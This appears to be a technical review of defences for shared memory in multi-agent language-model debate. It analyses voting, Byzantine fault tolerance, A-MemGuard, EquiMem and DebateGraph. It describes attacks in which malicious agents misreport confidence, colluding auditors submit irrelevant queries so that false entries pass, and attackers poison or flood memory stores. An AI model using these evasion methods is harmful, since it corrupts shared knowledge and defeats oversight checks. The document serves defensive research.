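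Under majority rule, the auditor's vote changes the result only when the other four split evenly. Their judgements then cancel out, so the auditor should follow its own. Requiring unanimity can therefore make the agents vote less carefully, and it also makes a decision easier to block.

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds positively to a change of vote. A designer may still want to treat the options differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a jury that presumes innocence, and a shared memory could similarly exclude new entries by default.

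### Byzantine fault tolerance

Computer scientists have a much older method for reaching decisions when some participants are unreliable. A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a component may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different recipients. The name comes from a thought experiment in which generals must agree on a plan of attack even though some may be traitors. Byzantine fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working correctly despite a limited number of such faults.

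In the standard case, n participants can tolerate f faulty ones only if n ≥ 3f + 1. The following argument shows why, for a network in which messages may arrive late:

1. The f faulty participants may never reply, so the others can't wait for more than n − f replies.
2. The missing replies may instead be late ones from honest participants. In that case, f of the replies that did arrive come from faulty participants.
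3. The honest replies, at least n − 2f of them, must outnumber the f faulty ones. This requires n − 2f > f, which is the same as n ≥ 3f + 1.

A team of six agents can therefore tolerate only one faulty member, the same number as a team of four. Tolerating two would take seven agents.

Even within this limit, the protocol guarantees only that the honest agents agree, not that their answer is true. If one of six agents is faulty and the five honest ones mistakenly believe that Hooper directed *E.T.*, those five can agree on Hooper while all of the protocol's guarantees still hold.

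Many debate systems don't need such a protocol, because a single program collects the votes and updates the memory. The program counts one vote from each auditor, so an auditor can't tell one peer that it approved and another that it refused. If the program is trustworthy, a simple majority vote among five auditors can withstand two malicious ones, as long as the three honest ones judge correctly. The 3f + 1 bound matters when several organisations keep their own copies of the memory and none of them controls the count.

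Meng and colleagues give two reasons why Byzantine fault tolerance is unsuitable for agents. One is that the designer doesn't know how many agents will be wrong. If all six agents share a base model, an error that affects two may well affect all six, which violates the assumption that at most one is faulty. This objection is serious because Byzantine fault tolerance offers no protection once there are more faults than it allows.

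Their other reason is that an agent may behave honestly in one context and badly in another, depending on its prompt, the memory and the other agents. This does make it harder to guarantee the limit on faulty participants that the protocol needs, since a different agent may fail on each update. But they are wrong to say that the protocol assumes honest participants can be recognised by their consistent behaviour. Nobody has to know which participants are faulty, and a faulty one may behave perfectly for a long time.

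### Agents that negotiate an agreement

Language-model agents may also fail to agree at all. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one number, with no number better than any other. In each round, the agents proposed numbers, gave reasons and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The run counted as a valid consensus if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

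With no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 15.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The overall rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Mentioning possible malicious agents in the prompt lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Even one malicious agent greatly reduced the success rate. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. In a shared memory, the equivalent would be a store that stays nearly empty because the agents rarely agree on what to write.

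The agents negotiated in text and did not follow an algorithm that guarantees agreement, so their failures don't show that Byzantine protocols fail. A program that counts yes-or-no votes on a finished entry would always reach a decision, so the results are more relevant to systems in which agents must first agree on an entry's wording. The tests also used a single strategy for the malicious agents and only two small models from one family, so stronger models may do better.

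### Weighting votes by confidence

Some systems weight votes unequally. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) introduces CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to agents with higher confidence. The paper reports good results with 85.7% of agents faulty (six out of seven), and finds that language-model agents are more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional software agents.

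This success far beyond the classical limit is consistent with the mathematics, because the limit applies to participants that can't judge from a message's content whether it is right. An agent can judge an answer to some extent, and if faulty agents report low confidence, one confident agent with the right answer can prevail over six others.

A malicious agent can simply report high confidence, however. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested CP-WBFT on seven agents: four running a strong model, two running a weaker one, and an adversary that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore one another's stated confidence:

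1. Each agent scores its own answer and every answer it receives from 0 to 1.
2. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the lowest, up to a fixed number F.
3. It revises its answer using the remaining ones and their scores.

These are the accuracies with all seven agents connected and F set to 3. The mathematics test had 100 problems and the common-sense test had 30 questions.

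| Test and method | Strong agents, before and after | Weak agents, before and after | Majority of the honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, CP-WBFT | 81% → 50% | 23% → 49% | 49.0% |
| Mathematics, Self-Anchored Consensus | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% | 78.0% |
| Common sense, CP-WBFT | 85% → 17% | 72% → 17% | 16.7% |
| Common sense, Self-Anchored Consensus | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% | 83.3% |

A single agent that misreported its confidence made the strong agents much less accurate. With receiver-side scoring, the strong agents kept most of their accuracy but gained nothing from the exchange, so one of them answering alone would have done about as well as the whole group.

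A shared memory should likewise ignore the confidence that a contributor states for its own entry. But scores assigned by the receiving agent depend on that agent's judgement. Lee and colleagues prove that, if the agents have enough connections and each has at most F unreliable neighbours, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. An agent that shares the adversary's misconception may still give the false answer a high score and keep it.

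In other systems, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents accept or reject it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in this design. Several malicious leaders in a row can delay a decision, because the group has to start again each time. The group may also accept a mediocre answer from an honest leader even when another agent has a better one.

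The contributor in a commit vote is in a similar position to the leader. Auditors who can only approve or reject its entry may accept a vague sentence even when one of them could have written a precise one. Letting them choose among several proposals would help, but with three or more options, strategic voting would again be possible.

### Diverse models and outside evidence

The best defence of voting is that most of these problems arise because the auditors are too similar or have too little information. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and their judgements are independent. Five independent auditors that are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority in 83.7% of cases, and 25 do so in 98.3%.

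Shared errors limit this improvement. Suppose each auditor is still right 70% of the time, but in one case out of five they all make the same mistake. A majority vote of five auditors is then right in 78.7% of cases, and adding more auditors can't raise this above 80%. Adding more copies of the same model is therefore much less useful than adding a model that makes different mistakes. A designer could also count agreement among copies of one model as a single vote.

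Even Meng and colleagues recommend mixing models. They report that their alternative to a vote, a score based on the auditors' searches, can also approve a false entry when most auditors share a misconception. In their example, four of five auditors associate a new job with New York, and the system commits to memory the false claim that Alice works there.

Different models can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same false entry. In the vote on who directed *E.T.*, three models from different companies may all retrieve "Tobe Hooper directed *E.T.*" from the shared memory and approve a new entry based on it. Their votes would be more informative if each model had to consult a source outside the memory, such as the film's credits, a database or a reference book, and the sources didn't copy from one another. Outside checks make every vote slower and more expensive, and they are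 possible only for claims that an outside source covers. For a claim about the agents' earlier work, the only evidence may be the agents' own record.

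## Testing each update against the memory already there

When no outside source covers a claim, a system can still check the claim's wording and compare the claim with entries already in the memory. The simplest safeguards check only the wording. Meng and colleagues rejected voting and instead built EquiMem, which calculates how well each proposed entry fits the existing memory.

### Checks on a single entry

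A language-model judge reads a proposed entry and scores its plausibility. In one of the examples from Meng and colleagues, an agent proposes that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and was born in Cincinnati, that Tobe Hooper directed *E.T.* and was born in Austin, and that the two directors therefore come from different cities. The judge scored this 0.78 out of 1, enough for the system to store it. Hooper is a real director and the conclusion follows from the premises. The judge received only the entry, so it had no chance to notice that the memory already named Spielberg as the director of *E.T.*

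Some entries are harmful only in certain situations. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stored rule to prioritize urgent-looking emails, which sounds sensible but can lead an agent to prioritize a phishing email. The paper cites a benchmark in which even advanced language-model detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries.

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model predicts poorly. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If the probabilities of n tokens are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity of the text is (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.0025 and the perplexity is about 4.5. On average, the model predicted each token about as well as if it were guessing among 4.5 equally likely options.

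Garbled text has a high perplexity, but a fluent falsehood doesn't. The entry about Hooper had a perplexity of 12.3, under the filter's limit of 18.5. An attacker can also reword an entry until it passes, and a true entry full of rare names or code numbers may fail.

The limit itself can cause the filter to discard harmless entries. Wei and colleagues tested a filter that first discards anything with a perplexity above 10,000, then sets a limit equal to the median perplexity of the batch plus the median distance from that median. If five entries have perplexities of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 30, the median is 10, the distances are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 20, and the limit is 10 + 2 = 12, so the filter discards the last entry. About half of any batch lies further from the median than the median distance, so if the values spread evenly on both sides, the filter discards about a quarter of the entries even when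 none is poisoned. In one test on health records with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 83.0% to 66.0% with this filter, and the attack still succeeded every time.

### Comparing the reasoning that each memory leads to

A-MemGuard, the system that Wei and colleagues propose, checks memories when an agent reads them:

1. The system retrieves several memories for a query, four by default.
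2. For each memory separately, the agent's model writes out how it would reason from that memory to a response. The system condenses this into a chain of linked concepts.
3. A judge model reads all the chains, writes a consensus plan and compares each chain with it.
4. The system drops the memories whose chains conflict with the consensus and saves those chains as lessons. If the agent's final plan resembles a saved lesson, the agent has to revise it.

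The comparison can expose the rule about urgent emails, because the other memories would lead the agent to treat a phishing email with suspicion.

A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%, according to the paper's abstract. That figure describes the retrieval stage of the health-records test, where the share of attacks that got a poisoned memory through that stage fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The share that changed the final result fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the search method. Almost all of these percentages are multiples of 1/47, so the test probably had 47 cases. On a set of common-sense questions, the share of attacks that changed the final result fell less, from 28–54% to 18–43%.

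A-MemGuard works better with more memories to compare. In one setup, the attack's final success rate was 42% with two retrieved memories and 4% with eight, because the honest memories outnumbered the poisoned ones by a wider margin. But *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that defeats A-MemGuard by flooding the store with consistent forged entries until they form the consensus. False entries could also become the consensus in a shared memory without an attacker, if agents with the same misconception wrote most of the entries on a subject.

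### EquiMem's score in a vector memory

EquiMem tests each update without a judge. For a vector memory, it scores a proposed entry using the positions of the stored embeddings and searches the auditors were already making.

1. **Detection.** The system counts how many stored entries lie close to the new one and divides this by the average count. The detection score is 1 minus the result. An entry in a crowded region turns up in many searches, so a contributor who wanted influence would aim for one.
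2. **Alignment.** The system takes one query from each auditor and runs it with and without the new entry. The alignment score is 1 minus the average change in the ranked results. Each auditor's change counts in proportion to its credibility, a number from 0 to 1.
3. **Combination.** The overall score is ρ = √(detection × alignment), so a high score on one part can't rescue an entry that does very badly on the other.
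4. **Commit.** The system stores the entry if ρ reaches a threshold, which is the median score of recently committed entries.

For the false entry about Hooper, Meng and colleagues report a detection score of 0.31. One auditor's search for "director of E.T." had returned an entry naming Spielberg as the top result, but with the new entry in the memory, the top result named Hooper. The alignment score was 0.18, so ρ was √(0.31 × 0.18) = 0.24. This was below the threshold of 0.52, so the system rejected the entry even though no agent had objected to it.

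The detection score of 0.31 in this example doesn't follow from the formula. The paper gives the entry's density as 1.42 times the average, and 1 − 1.42 is −0.42. According to the implementation notes, the system raises any score below 0.000001 to that value. The false entry would then have a ρ of about 0.0004, and the system would still reject it.

However, the formula would also reject most true entries. An entry of average density has a detection score of about 0. To reach a threshold of 0.52, the product of detection and alignment must be at least 0.27, so even an entry that changes no search results needs a density below 73% of the average. A true statement about one of the memory's main subjects would often fail. An entry on a subject that no other entry covers has a detection score of 1, whether it is true or false.

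EquiMem measures the change in search results with rank-biased overlap, which compares two ranked lists by the share of entries they have in common at each depth and gives more weight to the top places. Suppose one new entry takes first place among five results and pushes the others down by one. The shares in common at depths one to five are then 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. With the weights that Meng and colleagues use, the change is 0.50, or 0.79 if the weights aren't rescaled to add up to 1. They report 0.87 for the search about *E.T.*, which is possible in a memory of this size only if the contributor's statements count as several entries.

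Whatever the exact value, the measure responds to relevance as much as to falsehood. If an auditor asks where the director of *Jaws* was born and a contributor then adds that Spielberg was born in Cincinnati, the new entry should rank first in the search results. This changes the results as much as a false entry at the same rank would. An entry unrelated to the auditors' searches leaves the results unchanged and has perfect alignment.

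### What happens when auditors collude

An auditor can help a false entry pass by submitting a query on an unrelated subject, because the results will be the same with or without the entry. Auditor credibility is meant to prevent this. After each round, the system checks that every query is non-empty, well formed and drawn from the context the auditor declared. It raises the auditor's credibility for a valid query and lowers it for an invalid one.

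In the vector version, the credibility weight can't reduce a colluder's influence. The system multiplies each reported change by the auditor's credibility and divides the total by the number of auditors. A colluder reports a change of 0, which stays 0 at any weight, so lowering the colluder's credibility doesn't change the result.

For the earlier claim that Alice works in San Francisco, the paper gives a detection score of 0.61 and a threshold of 0.51. Suppose every honest auditor reports a change of 0.8.

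| Auditors | Alignment as printed | Resulting ρ | Alignment if divided by total credibility | Resulting ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Three honest, two colluding with credibility 1 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Three honest, two colluding with credibility 0 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

With the printed formula, two colluders get the false entry accepted even after losing all credibility. Dividing by the total credibility instead of the number of auditors would fix this. In the printed version, reducing an auditor's credibility never lowers the alignment score and can raise it, so false entries become easier to commit when an honest auditor loses credibility.

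A related problem is that the update rule lets an auditor regain credibility only in rounds where another auditor submits an invalid query. If δ is the share of invalid queries in a round, an invalid query changes an auditor's credibility from w to w(1 − δ), and a valid one changes it to w + δ(1 − w). When one of five auditors submits an invalid query, δ is 0.2 and that auditor's credibility falls from 1 to 0.8. In a round without invalid queries, δ is 0 and no credibility changes.

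Meng and colleagues say that an auditor recovers after a few clean rounds, and they prove that its credibility settles at 1 minus its long-run rate of invalid queries. The proof treats δ as a constant above zero. If only one auditor ever makes invalid queries, and does so in 5% of rounds, its credibility should settle at 0.95 according to the proof. But the printed rule cuts its credibility by a fifth after each invalid query and never restores it, so after ten invalid queries it is 0.11.

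The rule is also slow to lower the credibility of a single colluder whose queries are always invalid. That credibility is 0.33 after five rounds and falls below 0.1 only after eleven, not within the "few rounds" stated in the paper. A careful colluder might never lose credibility. In the paper's collusion attack, the colluder's query is the text of a stored entry far from the false one, so the query is non-empty and well formed. If the colluder retrieved that entry first, it could also declare the entry as part of its context.

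### EquiMem's score in a graph memory

In a graph memory, EquiMem writes new links to a hidden area so that agents cannot see them and organise opposition. It then calculates two shares for each new link. The local share is the proportion of the subject's existing links whose relations often occur with the new relation. The path share is the proportion of existing paths between the link's two ends that fit the new relation. The detection score is α × local share + (1 − α) × path share.

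To measure alignment, the system uses the paths that auditors have just followed through the graph. It picks one new link at random for each auditor and tests whether the link connects, through a compatible relation, to either end of that auditor's path. The alignment score is the average of these results, weighted by each auditor's credibility. A colluder here reports 1 instead of 0, so lowering its credibility does reduce its influence.

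This method can catch an entry that skips a step. In one example, a team has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. An agent picks up the mug and immediately records that it is hot and in the cabinet. The graph contains no heating step and no path from the mug to the cabinet, so ρ is 0.10, below the threshold of 0.48. When a perplexity filter let the same links through, the other agents concluded that the task was finished and scored zero.

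The weight α seems to be reversed as printed. Meng and colleagues define it as the share of new links whose ends are already connected by a path, and they want the score to give more weight to whichever check has more evidence. But α multiplies the local share, so the score ignores the path share when every new link has a path and uses only the path share when none does. An update made up entirely of links to people or places the graph has never mentioned would have a detection score of 0, because those links can't have an earlier path.

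Meng and colleagues acknowledge that relations with similar meanings also cause mistakes. In their example, the graph records that an apple is "located in" a fridge, and an agent tries to add that the apple is "inside" the fridge. The system rejects this true link, with a ρ of 0.08, because it has not yet seen the two relations together often enough to treat them as compatible. Meng and colleagues consider this mostly harmless because the fact is already in the graph. The mistake would matter more if the rejected link carried a new fact.

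Neither check looks for contradictions, which is a bigger limitation. Suppose *E.T.* has four links in the graph, three of which have relations that commonly occur with "directed by". A new "directed by" link would then have a local share of 0.75 whether it pointed to Hooper or Spielberg. A graph makes it easy to find two rival directors of one film, but EquiMem doesn't use it for that.

### Trust weights during retrieval

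After committing an entry, EquiMem keeps the entry's ρ as a trust weight. In a vector memory, the system multiplies the embedding by √ρ, which shortens it. This is supposed to make a doubtful entry less likely to appear in search results.

Whether the weighting lowers an entry's rank depends on how the search measures closeness. Cosine similarity divides by the length of each embedding, so shortening an embedding has no effect on its score. The weighting would work if the search used the dot product, which does not divide by length. In the earlier example, "Tobe Hooper directed *E.T.*" had a similarity of 0.94 to the question about the director's birthplace. With a trust weight of 0.25, its score would fall to 0.47, behind the entry about Cincinnati at 0.60.

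Ranking by straight-line distance can have the opposite effect. An entry with a length of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the query is 0.89 away from it. A trust weight of 0.36 reduces the entry's length to 0.6 and the distance to 0.80, so the less trusted version ranks higher.

In a graph memory, the system multiplies the trust weights along a path. This penalises a path with one doubtful link, as intended, but it also penalises long paths. A path of two links weighted 0.7 each scores 0.49, less than a single link weighted 0.5. Following several links is the main advantage of a graph memory, so a designer might prefer to rank a path by its weakest link.

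### The threshold before and after the window fills

EquiMem sets its threshold from a window of at least 30 committed scores. Until the window fills, the system accepts every update, according to the paper's appendix. With one contributor per round and five rounds per debate, filling the window takes the first six debates of a new memory.

Some of the paper's examples don't fit this rule. The system rejects the entry about Hooper in round two and the one about San Francisco in round three, which is possible only if the memory had already collected 30 scores from earlier questions or the experiments did not follow the rule. The same doubt applies to the results on LoCoMo, the test about long conversations. After a single round with MemoryBank, EquiMem scored 22.5 and the unprotected store scored 12.4, although each question came from a separate conversation.

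An almost empty memory is a problem even without this rule, and Meng and colleagues list it as a failure case. In their example, an agent correctly states that *Interstellar* came out before *The Martian*. The memory holds only two unrelated entries, so both parts of the score are 1. A false statement about the two films would have received the same score and therefore the highest possible trust weight.

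These high early scores affect the threshold. If more than half of the first 30 entries have a ρ close to 1, the median is also close to 1, and the system rejects nearly everything that follows.

The threshold also tends to rise over time, because the system calculates it only from accepted entries. Suppose the scores of proposed entries are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first full window has a median of about 0.5. After 30 more commits, every score in the window is above 0.5, the median is about 0.75 or higher, and at most about a quarter of new proposals pass. The thresholds in the worked examples all lie between 0.48 and 0.55, so either these memories were new or the system calculated the threshold differently. Including rejected entries in the median would stop the rise, but the system would then reject about half of all proposals, however good they were.

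### What the guarantee covers

Meng and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. They define the integrity gap as the difference in alignment between the best possible update and the one that the agents actually end up committing. With EquiMem, they say, the gap is at most

C₁ / (1 + κ) + C₂ × |ρ* − ρ*opt| + C₃ / √b

Here ρ* is the threshold, ρ*opt is the best possible threshold, b is the number of auditors, and the three Cs are unspecified constants. κ is the correlation between how detectable an entry is and how far its score is below 1.

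The first term never falls below C₁/2, because κ is a correlation and can't be greater than 1, yet the paper states that the gap vanishes as κ and b go to infinity and the threshold approaches its best value. More data can't reduce the first term either, because the paper defines detectability as 1 − ρ, which makes κ exactly 1 from the start. With five auditors, the last term is 0.45 × C₃. Without values for the constants, a designer can't work out how large the gap could be.

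The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the memory is true. The paper calculates alignment as 2ρ − 1, so a false entry with a high score counts as a good update. At most, the formula limits how badly the committed entries do on EquiMem's own score.

The paper is still in its first version, from May 2026, and its re-implementation notes do not resolve these problems. The experiments may have used different formulas from the printed ones, so someone who follows the paper might get different test results.

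### Test results without an attacker

The main tests of the safeguards used the same six Qwen agents, frameworks and stores as the comparison of debate with and without memory. These are the scores with the AutoGen framework and the MemoryBank store, averaged over five runs:

| Safeguard | HotpotQA | LoCoMo | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.5 | 20.2 | 62.1 | 21.4 |
| Unprotected memory | 33.6 | 21.4 | 64.9 | 25.6 |
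| Language-model judge | 39.2 | 29.2 | 68.6 | 31.6 |
| Perplexity filter | 43.7 | 30.6 | 70.9 | 37.6 |
| A-MemGuard | 41.1 | 34.1 | 74.0 | 39.1 |
| EquiMem | 52.0 | 39.6 | 79.2 | 46.8 |

On HotpotQA, EquiMem's 52.0% accuracy was 8.3 points above the best rival. EquiMem came first in all 48 combinations of framework, memory and test, beating the next best safeguard by 1.6 to 15.4 points, with an average lead of 7.9. A-MemGuard was tested only in the 24 combinations with vector memory. The spread between runs was often five points or more, so a single small lead is weak evidence, but such a consistent ranking is unlikely to be chance.

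The advantage shrank with other models. In Meng and colleagues' own results, EquiMem did not rank first with every model, although they write that it did. With a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the G-Memory store, the perplexity filter scored 59.4 on LoCoMo against 59.0 for EquiMem, and 70.8 on ALFWorld against 69.0. With Llama-3.1-8B, EquiMem's lead was sometimes as small as 0.5 points. They tested no model larger than eight billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the gate would help stronger models, which may write fewer false entries.

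The researchers removed the parts one at a time to find out which mattered. With AutoGen and MemoryBank, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 52.0% to 45.0% without the detection score and to 39.4% without the alignment score. With G-Memory, removing the path check lowered accuracy the most, from 52.5% to 38.7%. The path check therefore affected the results, even though the printed formula weights it oddly.

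In the MacNet framework, removing one component sometimes eliminated the whole benefit over unprotected memory, although the paper says every reduced version stayed clearly above it. Without alignment, MemoryBank's LoCoMo score was 20.7, the same as with no protection, and without the path check, G-Memory's HotpotQA score was slightly below its unprotected score.

Removing what the paper calls reweighting lowered scores by 2.8 to 6.0 points in all twelve MemoryBank combinations. Meng and colleagues describe this as removing the auditors' credibility weights, but they also say that honest auditors' weights stay close to their initial value. Removing weights that hardly vary should barely change the scores. Either the removed part also included the trust weights used in retrieval, or the software differed from the description.

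### Adversarial agents and cost

In further tests, one to three of the six agents were adversaries. With one adversary, EquiMem's scores stayed close to its scores without an attack. With three, they fell further but stayed above the scores without memory. Scores with the language-model judge or the perplexity filter fell much more and were often lower than with no memory. These tests did not include A-MemGuard.

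Meng and colleagues call the attacks adaptive, meaning that the attacker adjusts to the safeguard it faces. The poisoning attack, as printed, adjusts mainly to EquiMem's rivals. It ends by confirming that the false entry gets past the perplexity filter and the judge, but has no such step for EquiMem. In a vector memory, the attack places the entry near the centre of all the stored embeddings, where EquiMem is likely to find many neighbours and give a low detection score. In a graph memory, it links a well-connected node to one at least three links away. According to a comment in the algorithm, this link passes the local check but fails the path check.

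A more dangerous attacker would write about something the auditors aren't looking for. In the attack by Ahn and Chang, the false guidance is about a future question. The auditors' searches are about the present one, so the guidance would change few of their results and get a high alignment score. If the memory held little about the future question, the detection score would be high as well. EquiMem has not been tested against this attack.

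EquiMem's clearest advantage is its low overhead. It makes no extra calls to a language model, because it reuses the auditors' searches and only compares their results. On HotpotQA with MemoryBank, it added 0.9 seconds to a task, or 3.3%. The perplexity filter added 1.5%, the judge 60.2% and A-MemGuard 94.2%. With ten agents instead of six, EquiMem's overhead rose to 5.5%.

### Shared errors and true corrections

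EquiMem accepts the earlier false claim that Alice works in New York because it relies on the auditors' searches for evidence. Most of the auditors' queries reflect the same misconception, so the entry changes few of the results. The entry has a detection score of 0.68 and an alignment score of 0.72, which give it a ρ of 0.70, above the threshold of 0.55.

Meng and colleagues attribute this to the data, not the design. But EquiMem reuses the agents' own searches, which reduces the computation it needs and also means that the evidence reflects whatever the agents already believe.

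The score has a more basic weakness when the error is already in the memory. Suppose the memory names Hooper as the director of *E.T.* and an agent proposes Spielberg. An auditor's search for the film's director now returns Spielberg first instead of Hooper. If the two embeddings have similar positions, the scores are the same as before, with the names exchanged (0.31 for detection, 0.18 for alignment, and a ρ of 0.24), so the system rejects the correction.

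EquiMem's arithmetic doesn't depend on which statement is true, so it tends to protect whichever one entered the memory first. The paper says later evidence can raise or lower an entry's trust weight, but a rejected correction never enters the memory as evidence. Repeating the correction doesn't help, because it changes the searches by the same amount each time. Meanwhile, agents may add entries that build on the error, such as one about Hooper's other films, and make the error look better supported.

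Facts that change over time cause the same problem. If Alice moves from Boston to Chicago, the new entry displaces the old one in the search results, just as the false entry about San Francisco did. The system would need dates or an outside source to distinguish an update from a mistake.

### Keeping doubtful entries under review

These problems are worse because EquiMem can't reverse its rejection of an entry. *Before It Persists* proposes a less final rule for agents that process text and images. Its system, SAGE-Mem, can store an observation as evidence without treating it as a belief. It promotes the observation to a belief only if the observation has enough independent support and nothing conflicts with it. A correction about *E.T.* would stay available as evidence, but the conflict with Hooper would still block its promotion. It would also be hard to establish that support from copies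 of one model is independent.

*MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, keeps a verifier's scores, a record of use and any conflicts with other entries for each memory entry, and later uses them to rank, merge or retire entries. It outperformed the strongest competing memory in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 points. Checking entries only once accounted for the smaller part of the gain. The tests involved single agents doing software and web tasks, where success is easier to verify than the answer to an open question.

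Neither approach determines which of two conflicting entries is true. A system could leave that decision to the agents that read the memory. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* tested five memory mechanisms for debate, and only the one that showed agents the conflict met the paper's preset standard.

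## Showing agents a conflict instead of settling it in storage

If a memory names both Spielberg and Hooper as the director of *E.T.*, the system has to decide what to show an agent that asks about the film. Many systems choose one name and show only that. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan and colleagues argue that the store is the wrong place to make this choice. Debating agents can weigh the two claims against each other instead of relying on the crude rule that a store usually applies.

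### How stores settle contradictions

One simple way to settle a conflict in storage is to prefer the newest claim. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph memory that does this. A language model compares each new link with similar existing ones. If two links contradict each other about the same period, the system keeps the older one but marks it as no longer valid.

Other systems have a language model decide which claims to keep. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) shows a model each new fact beside the ten most similar entries. The model then adds the fact, updates or deletes an old entry, or changes nothing. It is supposed to delete entries that the new fact contradicts, so the newest claim tends to be the one kept here too. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) includes a similar prompt as a fallback, in which a new fact supersedes the one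 it contradicts. A store can also keep whichever claim has the highest trust score.

An attacker can exploit a rule that favours the newest claim by giving its lie a later date or, where the order of arrival decides, as in Zep, by writing last. The rule also fails in some honest disagreements. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three kinds of conflict and warns against treating them all alike:

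- A new state replaces an old one, as when Alice moves from Boston to Chicago.
- One of the claims was wrong all along, as with Hooper and *E.T.*
- Both claims hold in different contexts. Alice might work in Boston in winter and in Chicago in summer.

Choosing the newest claim works for Alice's move. It works for *E.T.* only if the right name happens to arrive last, and it discards a true claim when Alice has two workplaces.

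Many recent stores keep the losing claim. *Mem++* (2026) describes one that never deletes an entry and changes only its status. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists others, including TOKI, which keeps overridden facts in audit records, and APEX-MEM, which resolves a change only when a query arrives. Keeping old versions makes a mistake recoverable, but an agent still can't weigh a claim that the system leaves out of its prompt.

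### One conflict under two settings

DebateGraph, the system that Khan and colleagues built, is a graph memory. Each link carries its writer, a trust score, its supporting evidence, and the dates on which the system stored it and on which it became valid. If a newer claim supersedes a link, the system adds an end date and keeps both. When an agent needs information, the system handles conflicts as follows:

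1. It retrieves links and groups those with the same subject and relation. A group with two or more different objects is a possible conflict.
2. It drops groups whose relation normally has several objects. To measure this, it divides the number of subjects by the number of subject-object pairs. Ten films with one director each give 10/10 = 1, while ten films with 40 actors give 10/40 = 0.25, so two actors in one film don't count as a conflict.
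3. It ranks the rival claims. Claims that nothing has superseded come first, then those with later dates, then those with higher trust, then those with more writers. Each criterion matters only if the ones before it are tied.
4. A switch determines what reaches the prompt. With the switch set to "collapse", the agents see only the top claim. With the switch set to "surface", they see the whole ranked list, including each claim's writer, trust score, amount of evidence and whether another claim has superseded it.

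Suppose the memory holds these two claims about who directed *E.T.*:

| Claim | Valid from | Superseded | Trust | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobe Hooper | 31 March | No | 0.5 | 1 |
| Steven Spielberg | 1 March | No | 0.8 | 3 |

Hooper ranks first because his date is later, so Spielberg's higher trust and larger number of writers are not considered. Under collapse, the agents read that Hooper directed the film and see no sign that anyone disagreed. Under surface, Hooper is still listed first, but the agents can see that three writers named Spielberg, and they may also know the answer from training.

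Khan and colleagues say that current systems collapse conflicting claims. This is a little too strong, because Zep's prompt lists each retrieved fact with the date range in which it held, so an agent may see an outdated claim beside a current one.

### The result on 122 poisoned questions

In the experiments, three agents debated for two rounds and a judge gave the final answer. All of them ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Each prompt could include at most 1,500 tokens of retrieved text. Khan and colleagues tested five mechanisms they could switch off separately and set a threshold for each before the runs.

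The memory held conversations from LoCoMo. Of 603 questions, 122 had an answer that appeared as the object of a suitable link. For each of these, the researchers planted a rival link with the same subject and relation. They took the false object from another link with that relation, so a false city would replace a true one. They dated the false link 30 days later than the true one and attributed it to a fourth writer that took no part in the debate.

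| | Collapse | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.116 | 0.456 |
| Attacks that succeeded | 22 of 122 (18.0%) | 7 of 122 (5.7%) |
| Tokens per question | 11,318 | 11,550 |

The attack succeeded only under collapse on 16 questions and only under surface on one. If the two settings were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.0003. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in F1 is 0.267 to 0.414.

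F1 is a rough measure here because it counts shared words. In an example from Chhikara and colleagues, the right answer is "Alice was born in March" and a system answers "Alice is born in July". Three of the five words match, so the wrong answer gets an F1 of 0.6. But this weakness affects both settings, so it is unlikely to explain such a large difference between them.

At least 60% of the gain came from questions on which the attack failed under both surfacing and collapse. A rise of 0.340 over 122 questions is worth about 41 fully correct answers, and the 16 attacks that surfacing stopped can account for at most 16 of them. A likely reason for the rest is that collapse removed the true claim from the prompt. Agents often didn't repeat the lie, but without the true claim they lacked the fact they needed to answer correctly.

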